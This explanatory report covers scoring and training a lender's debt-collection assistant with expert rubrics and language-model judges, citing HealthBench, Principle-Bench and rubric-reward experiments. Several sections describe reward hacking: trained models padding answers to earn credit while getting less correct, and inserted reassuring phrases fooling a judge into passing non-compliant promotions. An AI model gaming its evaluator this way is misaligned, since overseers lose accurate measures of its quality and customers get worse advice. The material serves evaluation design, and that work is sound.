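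These groups should divide the work of setting thresholds. Customers and debt advisers are best placed to rank the harms, and standards bodies are best placed to define how to count them. The supervisor should set a minimum for the few worst harms, and firms should set the remaining thresholds and defend them. Before setting a minimum, the FCA could require lenders to report how often their assistants fail to hand over a customer in crisis, using the same counting method. After a year or two, it would have some evidence on which to base the minimum.

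## Scoring AI behaviour with expert rubrics and language-model judges

Software can check that a repayment doesn't exceed a customer's spare income. But a person or a language model has to read the conversation to judge whether the assistant explained that repayment in a way that was "fair, clear and not misleading", the FCA's wording for financial promotions. The lender can use either or both, and each can work from a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached.

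### People, rubrics and judges

Paying people to score conversations is expensive. When legal experts scored answers for *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, each answer cost about $1.50 per expert. At that rate, a lender with 20,000 conversations a month would pay $30,000 to have one person score each one, and a long conversation about debt probably costs more to score than a single legal answer. A language-model judge can score all 20,000 for far less.

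People also disagree. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far two reviewers' agreement exceeds chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 of the same 100 conversations and give the same verdict on 88. Two people who each passed 90% at random would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

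Even with carefully written criteria, experts agree only moderately when they score answers. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 finance and law professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 scoring criteria, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. Each criterion had to test one thing, include all the information needed to score it, and have a yes or no answer that most readers would agree on. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But when two experts used the criteria to score the same answers, their kappa was only 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. The two best language-model judges agreed with the experts about as well, with a kappa of about 0.60.

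A language-model judge can agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other, but its mistakes may still do more harm. If one of a lender's twenty reviewers misreads a type of hardship, the other nineteen may read it correctly, whereas a single judge will probably misread it in every conversation where it comes up.

Many developers have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. For *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a set of finance tests, three professionals reviewed a random 10% of the judged answers, and kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. Sampling is a reasonable check on ordinary cases, but it can easily miss rare failures such as threats.

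### HealthBench

Medicine has the best-known rubrics for AI. OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public version of the test, describes 5,000 realistic conversations and more than 48,000 criteria. A language-model judge checks each criterion separately, and the conversation's score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

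In the documentation's worked example, a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles asks about starting insulin. An answer earns 7 points for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear, 5 for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. An answer that earns all 22 points but loses 8 for an invented clinical fact scores 14 out of 22, or 0.64. An answer without invented facts that doesn't address her fear or tell her to consult her doctor scores 12, or 0.55, although many patients would be safer with it.

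Adding up points this way lets good qualities offset a dangerous one. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, scores compliance separately as pass or fail, and accuracy on its own scale from 0 to 2. An adviser fails if it guarantees returns, pressures the client or makes up facts about a product, however good the rest of its advice is. The lender should also treat threats and misstated consequences as automatic failures.

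Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the model OpenAI used as a judge.

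Differences between physicians, including how strictly they graded, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest ones would hardly have reduced disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only a small part of the total. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. The lender should therefore show its reviewers the account data that the assistant could see; otherwise they would have to guess whether a payment was affordable.

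Models have scored much higher than doctors on HealthBench. Doctors working without AI scored 0.13 in the original study, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60. Doctors who could use models from April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as those models on their own. Part of the gap between unaided doctors and models may come from the rubric, because 39% of the criteria concern completeness and a doctor typing a reply is likely to write less than a model.

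Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced a harder version, HealthBench Professional, based on clinicians' own work. In about a third of its examples, physicians were trying to make a model fail. Specialists with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100, against 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to Wizwand's results table, *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. By late May 2026 a system called MDIA led with 62.7. The comparison with doctors warrants some caution because OpenAI wrote the test and one of its models graded the doctors' answers.

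### Errors that a rubric misses

A high rubric score shows that an answer contains what the rubric's writers thought to ask for. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how rubrics score answers that also contain an error. They took model answers to medical questions, planted one clinical error in each, such as a wrong dose, and scored both versions with the same rubric. Clinicians checked a sample, and about 80% of their reviews found that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

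The original and altered answers most often received the same score. On HealthBench, the probability that the original outscored the altered version, counting a tie as half, was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. It was close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per conversation compared with HealthBench's eleven. Wrong doses and wrong numerical cut-offs were among the errors the rubrics detected least, even though clinicians agreed that they mattered. An answer that gives a hundred times the right dose can still meet a criterion such as "gives advice on the dose".

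Adding a criterion for each type of error helped, but these criteria specified exactly what the judge should look for. With them, the judge caught 91% of fabricated evidence but also flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly recent ones. Farrow and colleagues then split answers into separate claims and searched for evidence on each. This method found most of the planted errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified that the original answers were error-free.

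Many of the facts the lender's assistant states are in the loan record, so software can check the amount, date and charge given in each conversation against it. The language-model judge then only has to assess questions such as whether the customer could follow the explanation.

The way a criterion awards its points also affects the score. Suppose 6 points go to any answer that mentions at least one of the amount, the date and the effect on the customer's credit record. An answer that gives only the amount earns all 6, but if the lender splits the criterion into three worth 2 points each, the same answer earns 2. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split criteria of this kind in HealthBench Professional and regraded the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. Splitting criteria that required every item in a list raised scores, because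 answers could then earn partial credit.

Across the whole test, the changes amounted to a few points, and the ranking of the six models stayed the same. Bundled criteria are therefore a minor problem when choosing between models. They matter more to a lender that has set a 90% threshold, because its assistant might pass or fail depending on whether a list of requirements was written as one criterion or several.

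### Principle-Bench

Medical rubrics can refer to clinical evidence, while conduct standards often can't. The most direct test of judges on a conduct standard is Principle-Bench, which Sarkar (2026) presents in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*. It has 168 invented scenarios about promoting cryptoassets. Some test the FCA's rule that promotions be fair, clear and not misleading, and others test the Consumer Duty. The scenarios come in four sets:

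- 100 originals.
- 30 paraphrases, which share few words with the examples the methods had to work from.
- 28 adversarial texts, with at least three phrases inserted that point towards the wrong verdict.
- 10 borderline texts.

Sarkar assesses each method on four properties: its accuracy, whether that accuracy holds after paraphrasing, whether it holds with the inserted phrases, and calibration, which is how closely the method's stated probabilities match actual outcomes.

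The simplest of the six methods counts keywords. Three use embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, to measure how close the text is to examples of good and bad promotions. The fifth is a language-model judge, gpt-oss:120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The last is a cascade, which counts keywords first and uses the judge only when the keyword score is between 0.4 and 0.6, as it was for 89% of the texts.

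The table shows results on the original texts. Calibration error is the error that remained after Sarkar had adjusted each method's probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy, promotions rule | Accuracy, Consumer Duty | Calibration error, promotions rule | Calibration error, Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| BGE embeddings | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
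| mxbai embeddings | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Language-model judge | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Cascade | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Only the judge and the cascade that relies on it did much better than guessing. Both did worse on the Duty, perhaps because whether a promotion is misleading can be judged from the promotion itself, while whether an outcome is good also depends on the customer and on what happens later.

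In about 98% of pairs of one compliant and one non-compliant Duty text, the judge scored the compliant text higher. But it got only 74% of the verdicts right, so its pass mark was probably in the wrong place. A developer could check for this by trying other pass marks on labelled examples.

If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the texts it gives an 80% chance of complying do comply. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of texts that comply, calculated over groups of texts with similar stated probabilities and weighted by group size. If a judge gives 50 texts a 90% chance and only 35 comply, the gap for that group is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The calibration error of Sarkar's judge was initially between 0.22 and 0.27. Sarkar reduced it to the figures in the table by using 20 labelled scenarios to fit a curve that converts raw scores into more realistic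 probabilities. Any lender that asks staff to read the conversations its judge is unsure about needs to do something similar, because otherwise a stated 90% doesn't correspond to a known chance of complying.

The inserted phrases lowered the judge's accuracy the most. Accuracy on the promotions rule stayed high, at 0.92, but on the Consumer Duty it fell from 0.74 to 0.27. A typical insertion was "Client can absorb a total loss" in an otherwise unacceptable promotion. The judge treated the statement as evidence and passed the promotion. The embedding methods did best on these texts, scoring 0.67, because the phrases barely affected them. Sarkar calls the result compliance theatre. A developer who trained an assistant on such a judge's verdicts would reward it for using phrases like these.

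The cascade failed differently. It got every verdict wrong on the adversarial texts for the promotions rule, although the judge alone got 92% right. The inserted phrases made the keyword counter highly confident in the wrong answer, so the cascade never passed the texts to the judge. The first filter in a cascade therefore needs its own adversarial test.

Sarkar also ran a second judge, kimi-k2.6, from a different family of models. The table shows its agreement with the first.

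| Texts | Kappa, promotions rule | Kappa, Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Paraphrased | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Borderline | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.57 | 0.16 |

The borderline figures rest on about eight texts, so they mean very little. The low agreement of 0.16 shows only that the two judges reached different verdicts, which could happen because the phrases influenced only one of them or because the texts had become ambiguous. It therefore doesn't confirm, as Sarkar thinks it does, that the fault lies in the model rather than the texts. If a promotion states that the client can absorb a total loss, and the judge has no other information about the client, it isn't obvious that the judge should ignore the statement. The practical remedy is to give the judge the client's records so that it can check the statement.

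The benchmark has other limits. The same language model wrote the scenarios and served as the main judge. Sarkar alone set the labels, using a rubric fixed in advance, and no outside expert checked them. The sets are also small: an accuracy of 0.27 is about 4 correct verdicts out of 15, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 52%. The fall in accuracy is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The judge also dates from 2025, and a newer one might do better. A lender could cheaply repeat the test on its own judge, using its own conversations and the reassuring phrases its assistant tends to produce.

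### A pilot with a "high average match rate"

Firms have started using similar tools. The FCA's July 2026 review of outcomes monitoring describes a firm that piloted an AI tool for finding communications that might confuse or mislead particular groups of customers. The tool produced a comprehension score, a map of where readers' attention would go, a risk matrix and suggested improvements. The firm tried it on "a handful of communications" that people had already tested, and reported a "high average match rate" between the tool's findings and theirs.

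The FCA lists this as good practice but gives neither the number of communications nor the match rate. Suppose there were six and the tool matched the human findings on all of them. By the same calculation as for the 300 test conversations, the true match rate could still be as low as 61%. An average match rate also doesn't show which findings matched. If only one of the six communications was misleading, a tool that approved everything would match the human findings on 83% of them but miss the misleading one.

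A more useful trial would include perhaps 50 communications that had confused real customers and 50 that had not, with results reported separately for each group. The FCA recommends using AI in addition to human review, and the pilot supports little more than that. Even an unproven tool might help a small firm with no customer panel catch a confusing sentence before customers see it.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

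A lender that knows how often its judge is wrong can correct for it. It needs two figures from conversations that people have also reviewed. Sensitivity is the judge's recall for true failures, and specificity is the share of good conversations that it clears. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that dates from 1978:

true failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

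Suppose the judge flags 12% of conversations, catches 80% of true failures and clears 95% of good conversations:

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.093

The true failure rate is about 9.3%, or 93 failures in 1,000 conversations. The judge flags 75 of these failures and wrongly flags 5% of the 907 good conversations, or 45, for a total of 120 flags. More than a third of its flags are false alarms, and it misses 18 or 19 real failures.

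False alarms matter more as the assistant improves. If only 1% of conversations were failures, the same judge would flag nearly 6%. At high failure rates the judge flags too few conversations, because it misses more failures than it wrongly flags. An unreliable judge therefore makes good and bad systems look more alike. Inspect Evals' reruns of HealthBench fit this pattern. With a smaller model as the judge, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.16 to 0.22, GPT-4o's stayed at 0.32, and o3's fell from 0.60 to about 0.51, though the o3 rerun used only 250 conversations.

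The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks. If the judge has read 10,000 conversations, and its error rates come from 100 failures and 100 good conversations that people labelled, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 14% for the true rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because it applies to the good conversations, which make up more than 900 in every 1,000. Under their rule for dividing up the labelling, people would label nearly four good conversations for every failure, which would narrow the interval by about a fifth.

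A lender that wants only the failure rate would do better without the judge. Having people read 200 random conversations would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, compared with nearly 6 for the judge and its 200 labels. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to beat using the same human effort without a judge.

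The judge is more useful for finding failures. In a month with 20,000 conversations, it would flag 2,400, of which about 1,490 would be real failures that staff could correct. It would miss about 370 more among the 17,600 it cleared. If staff read all the flagged conversations and a random 500 of the rest, they would expect to find about ten missed failures in the sample, which is enough to notice if the judge started missing many more. At $1.50 per conversation, this would cost $4,350, compared with $30,000 for reading all 20,000.

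The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that comparisons can rank systems in the wrong order when this assumption fails. Suppose a new version of the assistant fails 12% of the time but sounds so reassuring that the judge catches only half of its failures. The judge flags 10.4% of its conversations. With the old sensitivity of 80%, the formula gives a failure rate of 7.2%, so the new version looks better than the old one when it is worse. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data comparing two models on biology questions.

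The lender therefore needs new human labels for each major version. It should be especially wary of a judge whose sensitivity and specificity sum to barely more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The calculation also assumes the human labels are correct. Since experts agree at a kappa of around 0.6, the lender should have at least two people label each conversation and discuss any disagreements.

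### Testing financial advice without a verdict

Some failures can be identified without judging whether a reply was good, and tests of financial advice have been moving towards checking for these. In 2023 John Nay tested language models on fiduciary duty, an adviser's obligation to act in the client's best interests, but those models are now several generations old. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational agents should meet a similar standard, given how much people confide in them. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a version that is easier to check, requiring a model in the role of financial adviser to understand a client's financial position before giving specific personal advice.

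Research from October 2026 suggests that the concrete version is more useful. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked the same Americans in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take. In the full panel, 41% changed their answer. The researchers gave seven recent models the details of 800 of these households twice, varying only the answer about risk. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by about 4 points at most.

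Some of that movement is right, since people who want less risk should hold fewer stocks. But a single answer is a noisy measure of what someone wants, and the models treated it as precise. Telling them to act in the client's best interest made almost no difference, but having the adviser ask one clarifying question did help. In a scripted test where the client then corrected the answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client instead confirmed that the change was real, the models still responded to it.

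A consistency test can't show that advice is right, because an adviser that told everyone to put half their money in stocks would be perfectly consistent. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) assesses whether advice is right by comparing AI models' recommendations with the best choices in an economic model of saving over a lifetime. This comparison depends on the economic model's assumptions rather than on a judge's opinion.

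The lender could adopt the consistency test with little effort. It would give the assistant an invented customer twice, with the same income and bills, changing only whether she says she can manage £80 a month or "maybe £120 if I'm careful". If the proposed payment rises by £40 and the assistant hasn't asked what she would have to give up, the lender has found a failure that a judge could easily miss when reading either conversation alone.

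## Choosing whether to train on the criteria or only test with them

A lender that has criteria for its missed-payments assistant, and a judge to apply them, can train on the scores, treat them as limits on another goal, use them to decide whether to release a version to customers, or hold them back to check everything else.

### Four uses of the same criteria

Using the criteria as a training reward changes the assistant's behaviour directly, including in situations for which nobody wrote an example. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves quality. The score also becomes weaker evidence of quality, because the assistant has been trained to raise it.

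A criterion can instead act as a constraint while the assistant pursues another goal. The lender might reward clear explanations, give no reward to a reply that contains a threat, and have software block any payment above the customer's spare income. Once a reply is inside the limit, going further earns no extra reward, so there is less pressure to exploit the criterion. But someone has to choose the limit, the assistant may stay just inside it, and a crude limit blocks good replies. For example, a ban on mentioning court action would also block an honest answer to a customer who asks what happens next.

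Developers can use the criteria only as a release test, to decide whether a finished version of the assistant reaches customers. Because the assistant hasn't trained on the results, a pass is stronger evidence that it meets the standard than it would be if it had. But testing doesn't fix the problems it finds, and when an assistant fails, developers usually adjust it and try again. If they build twenty versions and release the one with the highest score, they have selected partly for scoring errors in that version's favor.

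A held-out check stays out of both training and targets so that it can reveal gaming. If the judge's marks rise from one version to the next while debt specialists think the conversations are getting worse, the lender knows something is wrong with the marks. Such checks tend to be slow or expensive. They also become less useful over time, because each time the developer changes the system in response to a check, that check becomes a little more like a target.

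### Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, traces Goodhart's law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Part of the effect is simple arithmetic and occurs even when no one behaves badly.

Suppose a judge's score for each answer is the answer's true value plus an error, and that value and error are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers averages about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Because value and error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of that score on average, so the answer's true value averages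 only about 1.8.

The judge overrates the winner by about 1.8, although it doesn't overrate the average answer. It is also fairly good by the usual measure, the correlation between score and true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives this correlation as 1 ÷ √(1 + *r*), where *r* is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true value. Here *r* is 1, so the correlation is 0.71.

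Selecting from more answers still helps in this example. The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers has a score of about 5.4 and a true value of about 2.7. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) wouldn't count this as a Goodhart effect, because the true value keeps rising with the score. It calls the effect "strong" only when raising the score drives the true value to its minimum.

Even a rare trick that fools the judge is enough to make the true value fall. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 to the judge's score and takes 3 from the true value. A batch of 100 answers has a less than 10% chance of containing the phrase, and the true value of the judge's top-scoring answer averages about 1.3. A batch of 10,000 almost certainly contains it, and that average drops to about −2. Training a model on a score is like picking the top-scoring answer from a very large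 batch, so a judge that looked reliable on a few hundred ordinary answers may fail badly once training begins.

*Embedded Agency* calls the first pattern regressional and uses "extremal" for a relationship that stops holding far outside the range where anyone checked it. It also lists causal and adversarial forms. In a causal case, customers who read the summary to the end might understand their arrangement better, but forcing everyone to scroll down would not improve their understanding. In an adversarial case, someone with a different aim deliberately exploits the measure.

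### Duties that nobody can measure

Some of an assistant's duties are much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed the same problem for employers. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking and concentrate on the basic skills that the tests measured.

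Their model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. For example, a builder might willingly work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and divide the time between speed and workmanship as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing early, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on workmanship, so the builder puts every hour into speed. When the job is worthless without workmanship, the best contract has no bonus, even if speed is easy to measure and the builder doesn't mind financial risk. This result depends on the two kinds of work being equally tiring, so that any bonus for one makes the builder stop doing the other.

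In the less extreme version, and leaving risk aside, the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is:

bonus = value of the measured work − (unmeasured work displaced × its value)

Suppose an extra hour of test preparation is worth 10 to pupils but displaces half an hour of other teaching, which is worth 12 an hour. The best bonus for the extra hour is 10 − 0.5 × 12, or 4. If the extra hour displaces a whole hour of other teaching, the best bonus is −2, so the school would do better to discourage test preparation. If the people receiving the bonus dislike risk and the measure is noisy, the incentive should be weaker still.

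A model resembles this worker in some ways. Before it is trained on the lender's criteria, it already does many unmeasured things reasonably well, such as staying on the subject, much as the builder works carefully for a fixed wage. Training on a few criteria can weaken those habits, much as the quality of care declined in areas outside the QOF's paid indicators.

The comparison with employees doesn't hold for effort. A model doesn't tire, dislike risk or work for a wage, and writing another paragraph takes it almost no effort. It can therefore meet the measured criteria by adding material without cutting anything. The scarce resource is the customer's attention, and an answer can include everything in the rubric and still be too long for a worried person to use. Unlike an employer, a developer can also go back to last week's version of the model or grade thousands of attempts at the same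 task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies also apply well to AI systems. An employer who can't measure how well a job is done can restrict competing activities instead of paying for results, which is the argument for using constraints. The employer can also put the measurable tasks into one job and the rest into another. Similarly, the lender could use ordinary software to calculate payments and test it as strictly as it likes, while the language model handles the conversation under much weaker pressure to raise a score.

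### Experiments on training with rubrics

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem in an artificial setting. They used a fixed "gold" model in place of human opinion and optimised against a proxy, an imperfect copy of the gold model's preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result: the gold score rose and then declined as the trained model moved further from its starting point. Researchers use the term "over-optimisation" for the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one.

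Developers have since begun to train on rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own weighted criteria, and a problem with one checkable answer has a rubric with one criterion. The gains can be large. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained two small open models on rubrics in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, which raised their averages over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6 for the model with 4 billion parameters and from 44.0 to 50.4 for the one with 8 billion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining rubrics for open questions with checkable rewards for closed ones did better than using either alone.

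The averages make the medical results look better than they were. On HealthBench, the smaller model's coverage score, which used criteria of the kind it had trained on, rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after training. But its appropriateness score, which used criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judges who saw the answers without any rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs. The trained model wrote four times as much. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text.

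A small experiment could have predicted this. Before training, the researchers edited 300 of the original model's answers and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless, risky test made almost no difference. Replacing the key advice with a bare mention of one more item could therefore raise an answer's score.

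Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate faults in the judge from faults in the rubric. They trained a model with a weak judge, and every 25 steps they measured the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. In medicine this share rose from 39% to 65%. The weak judge accepted answers that met half of a two-part criterion, credited things the answer had only implied, and accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. With a strong judge the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

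Even training with the strong judge didn't make the answers better overall. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and under 9% was for being correct or avoiding something bad. A lender's rubric could easily have the same imbalance, since it is easier to list what an explanation should contain than all the ways it can mislead.

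### Remedies that worked, and how far

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining problem mainly to what the rubric leaves out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it more to how the points are combined, and tests this by changing the scoring method while keeping the same medical criteria. The table gives its results for the smaller model.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
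| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Criteria in groups, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a failure clause | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A failure clause names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the score most. Suppose a repayment explanation earns 2 points each for the amount, the date and the effect on the customer's credit record. The assistant gets each of the first two right 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. If the points are simply added, improving any of these rates by 10 percentage points raises the expected score by 0.2 points. If the explanation instead earns 6 points for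 getting all three right and nothing otherwise, and the assistant's successes are independent, the same improvement adds about 0.49 points for the credit record and 0.11 for the amount.

Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up the points is part of the cause but probably not all of it. None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. The untrained model's cautious answers missed most of what the coverage criteria required, so part of the difference reflects a trade-off between appropriateness and coverage. Training on good example answers instead of scores worked better, raising appropriateness to 66.3, but it also lowered the larger model's score on a hard science test by 12 points.

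Another remedy is to make the target less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They graded answers with the cheap judge used for training and with a stronger one that cost twenty times as much. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the cheap judge climbed to 72%, while its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Averaged over the last third of training, dropout raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. If a rubric states the same requirement twice, it is better to drop both copies together, because the model could otherwise still earn the reward from the remaining copy.

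But dropout mostly slowed the decline. In science, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% without dropout and ended at about 46%, compared with about 53% with dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak, around step 200, would have helped far more than dropout did. Finding the peak requires a better judge than the one used for training, but that judge only has to score an occasional sample. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside judge, which is how much a model's answers still depend on being given the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this dependence reached its lowest point within 100 steps of the panel's best score.

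Other work changes the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Both address real causes, but a revised rubric is still a proxy and needs its own held-out check.

These experiments used small models (1.7 to 32 billion parameters), and language models did most of the final grading. None of the experiments trained a model on a conduct standard. The same training also improved writing, where appropriateness rose by 16 points, so rubric rewards don't always do harm. A lender can't tell in advance whether a rubric reward will help or do harm, so it should test the reward on a small scale before relying on it.

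### A health algorithm with the wrong objective

A system can also do harm by achieving its objective accurately. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicted medical costs. Cost seemed a sensible proxy for need because sicker patients usually cost more and insurers already had the data.

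The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. If Black and White patients had needed to be equally sick to be enrolled automatically, the Black share of those enrolled would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

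The researchers then trained three new versions that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. All three versions predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little reason to prefer one over the others. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

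Nobody had gamed anything, and assessing cost more accurately would not have helped. The lender would have the same problem if its assistant learned to predict which customers will repay and gave them the most help. The assistant could predict repayment accurately while neglecting the customers in most difficulty. A held-out measure of need, split by group, would show the problem.

Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that state officials wrote to the company the day after publication, asking it to prove the algorithm wasn't biased or stop using it. A 2024 federal rule bars health providers from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. According to a letter from the US health department (HHS), users must also make reasonable efforts to identify the risk of discrimination in tools whose inputs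 measure race, sex, age or certain other traits. The cost algorithm left out race but used age and sex, so this duty could have applied to it. But its fault was in what it was trained to predict, which a review of the inputs alone could have missed.

Courts have since struck down parts of the rule that concern gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts and confirms that the rest of the rule, including the section on decision tools, remains in force. It is less certain how strictly the government will enforce the rule, as the American College of Radiology noted in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, summarised by the University of Minnesota, about 65% used predictive models. About 61% of hospitals had checked their models for accuracy, but only 44% had checked them for bias.

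Checking the target needn't take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisited the cost example and identified the least biased of the three targets using 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available.

### Deciding which criteria to train on

The lender can put each criterion through five questions before it trains on anything.

1. **Can software enforce it?** If there is never a good reason to break it, the lender should build it into the software and leave it out of the reward.
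2. **Would one failure do serious harm?** If so, it should be a constraint that no number of other points can offset, with a separate set of test conversations for release.
3. **What is the cheapest way to satisfy it?** The lender can edit a few hundred answers by adding a name, a disclaimer or a summary, or by deleting the key advice. If a useless edit raises the score, the criterion isn't ready to be a reward.
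4. **Does the judge hold up under pressure?** It should agree with people on this particular criterion, including on texts with reassuring phrases like those that misled the judge in Principle-Bench.
5. **Will an independent measure of the same outcome remain?** Without one, the lender could not tell whether a rising reward meant anything.

A criterion that passes all five questions is reasonably safe to train on. Most such criteria are either narrow requirements that software can check against a record, or small groups of requirements that help the customer only when the assistant meets all of them. The table applies the questions to the missed-payments assistant.

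| Criterion | Best use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct amount, date and charge | Reward | Software can check each against the loan record |
| Clear explanation of the arrangement | Reward, as one all-or-nothing group | Safe only if the judge passes the third and fourth questions |
| Affordable payment | Constraint | Software can block anything above the limit |
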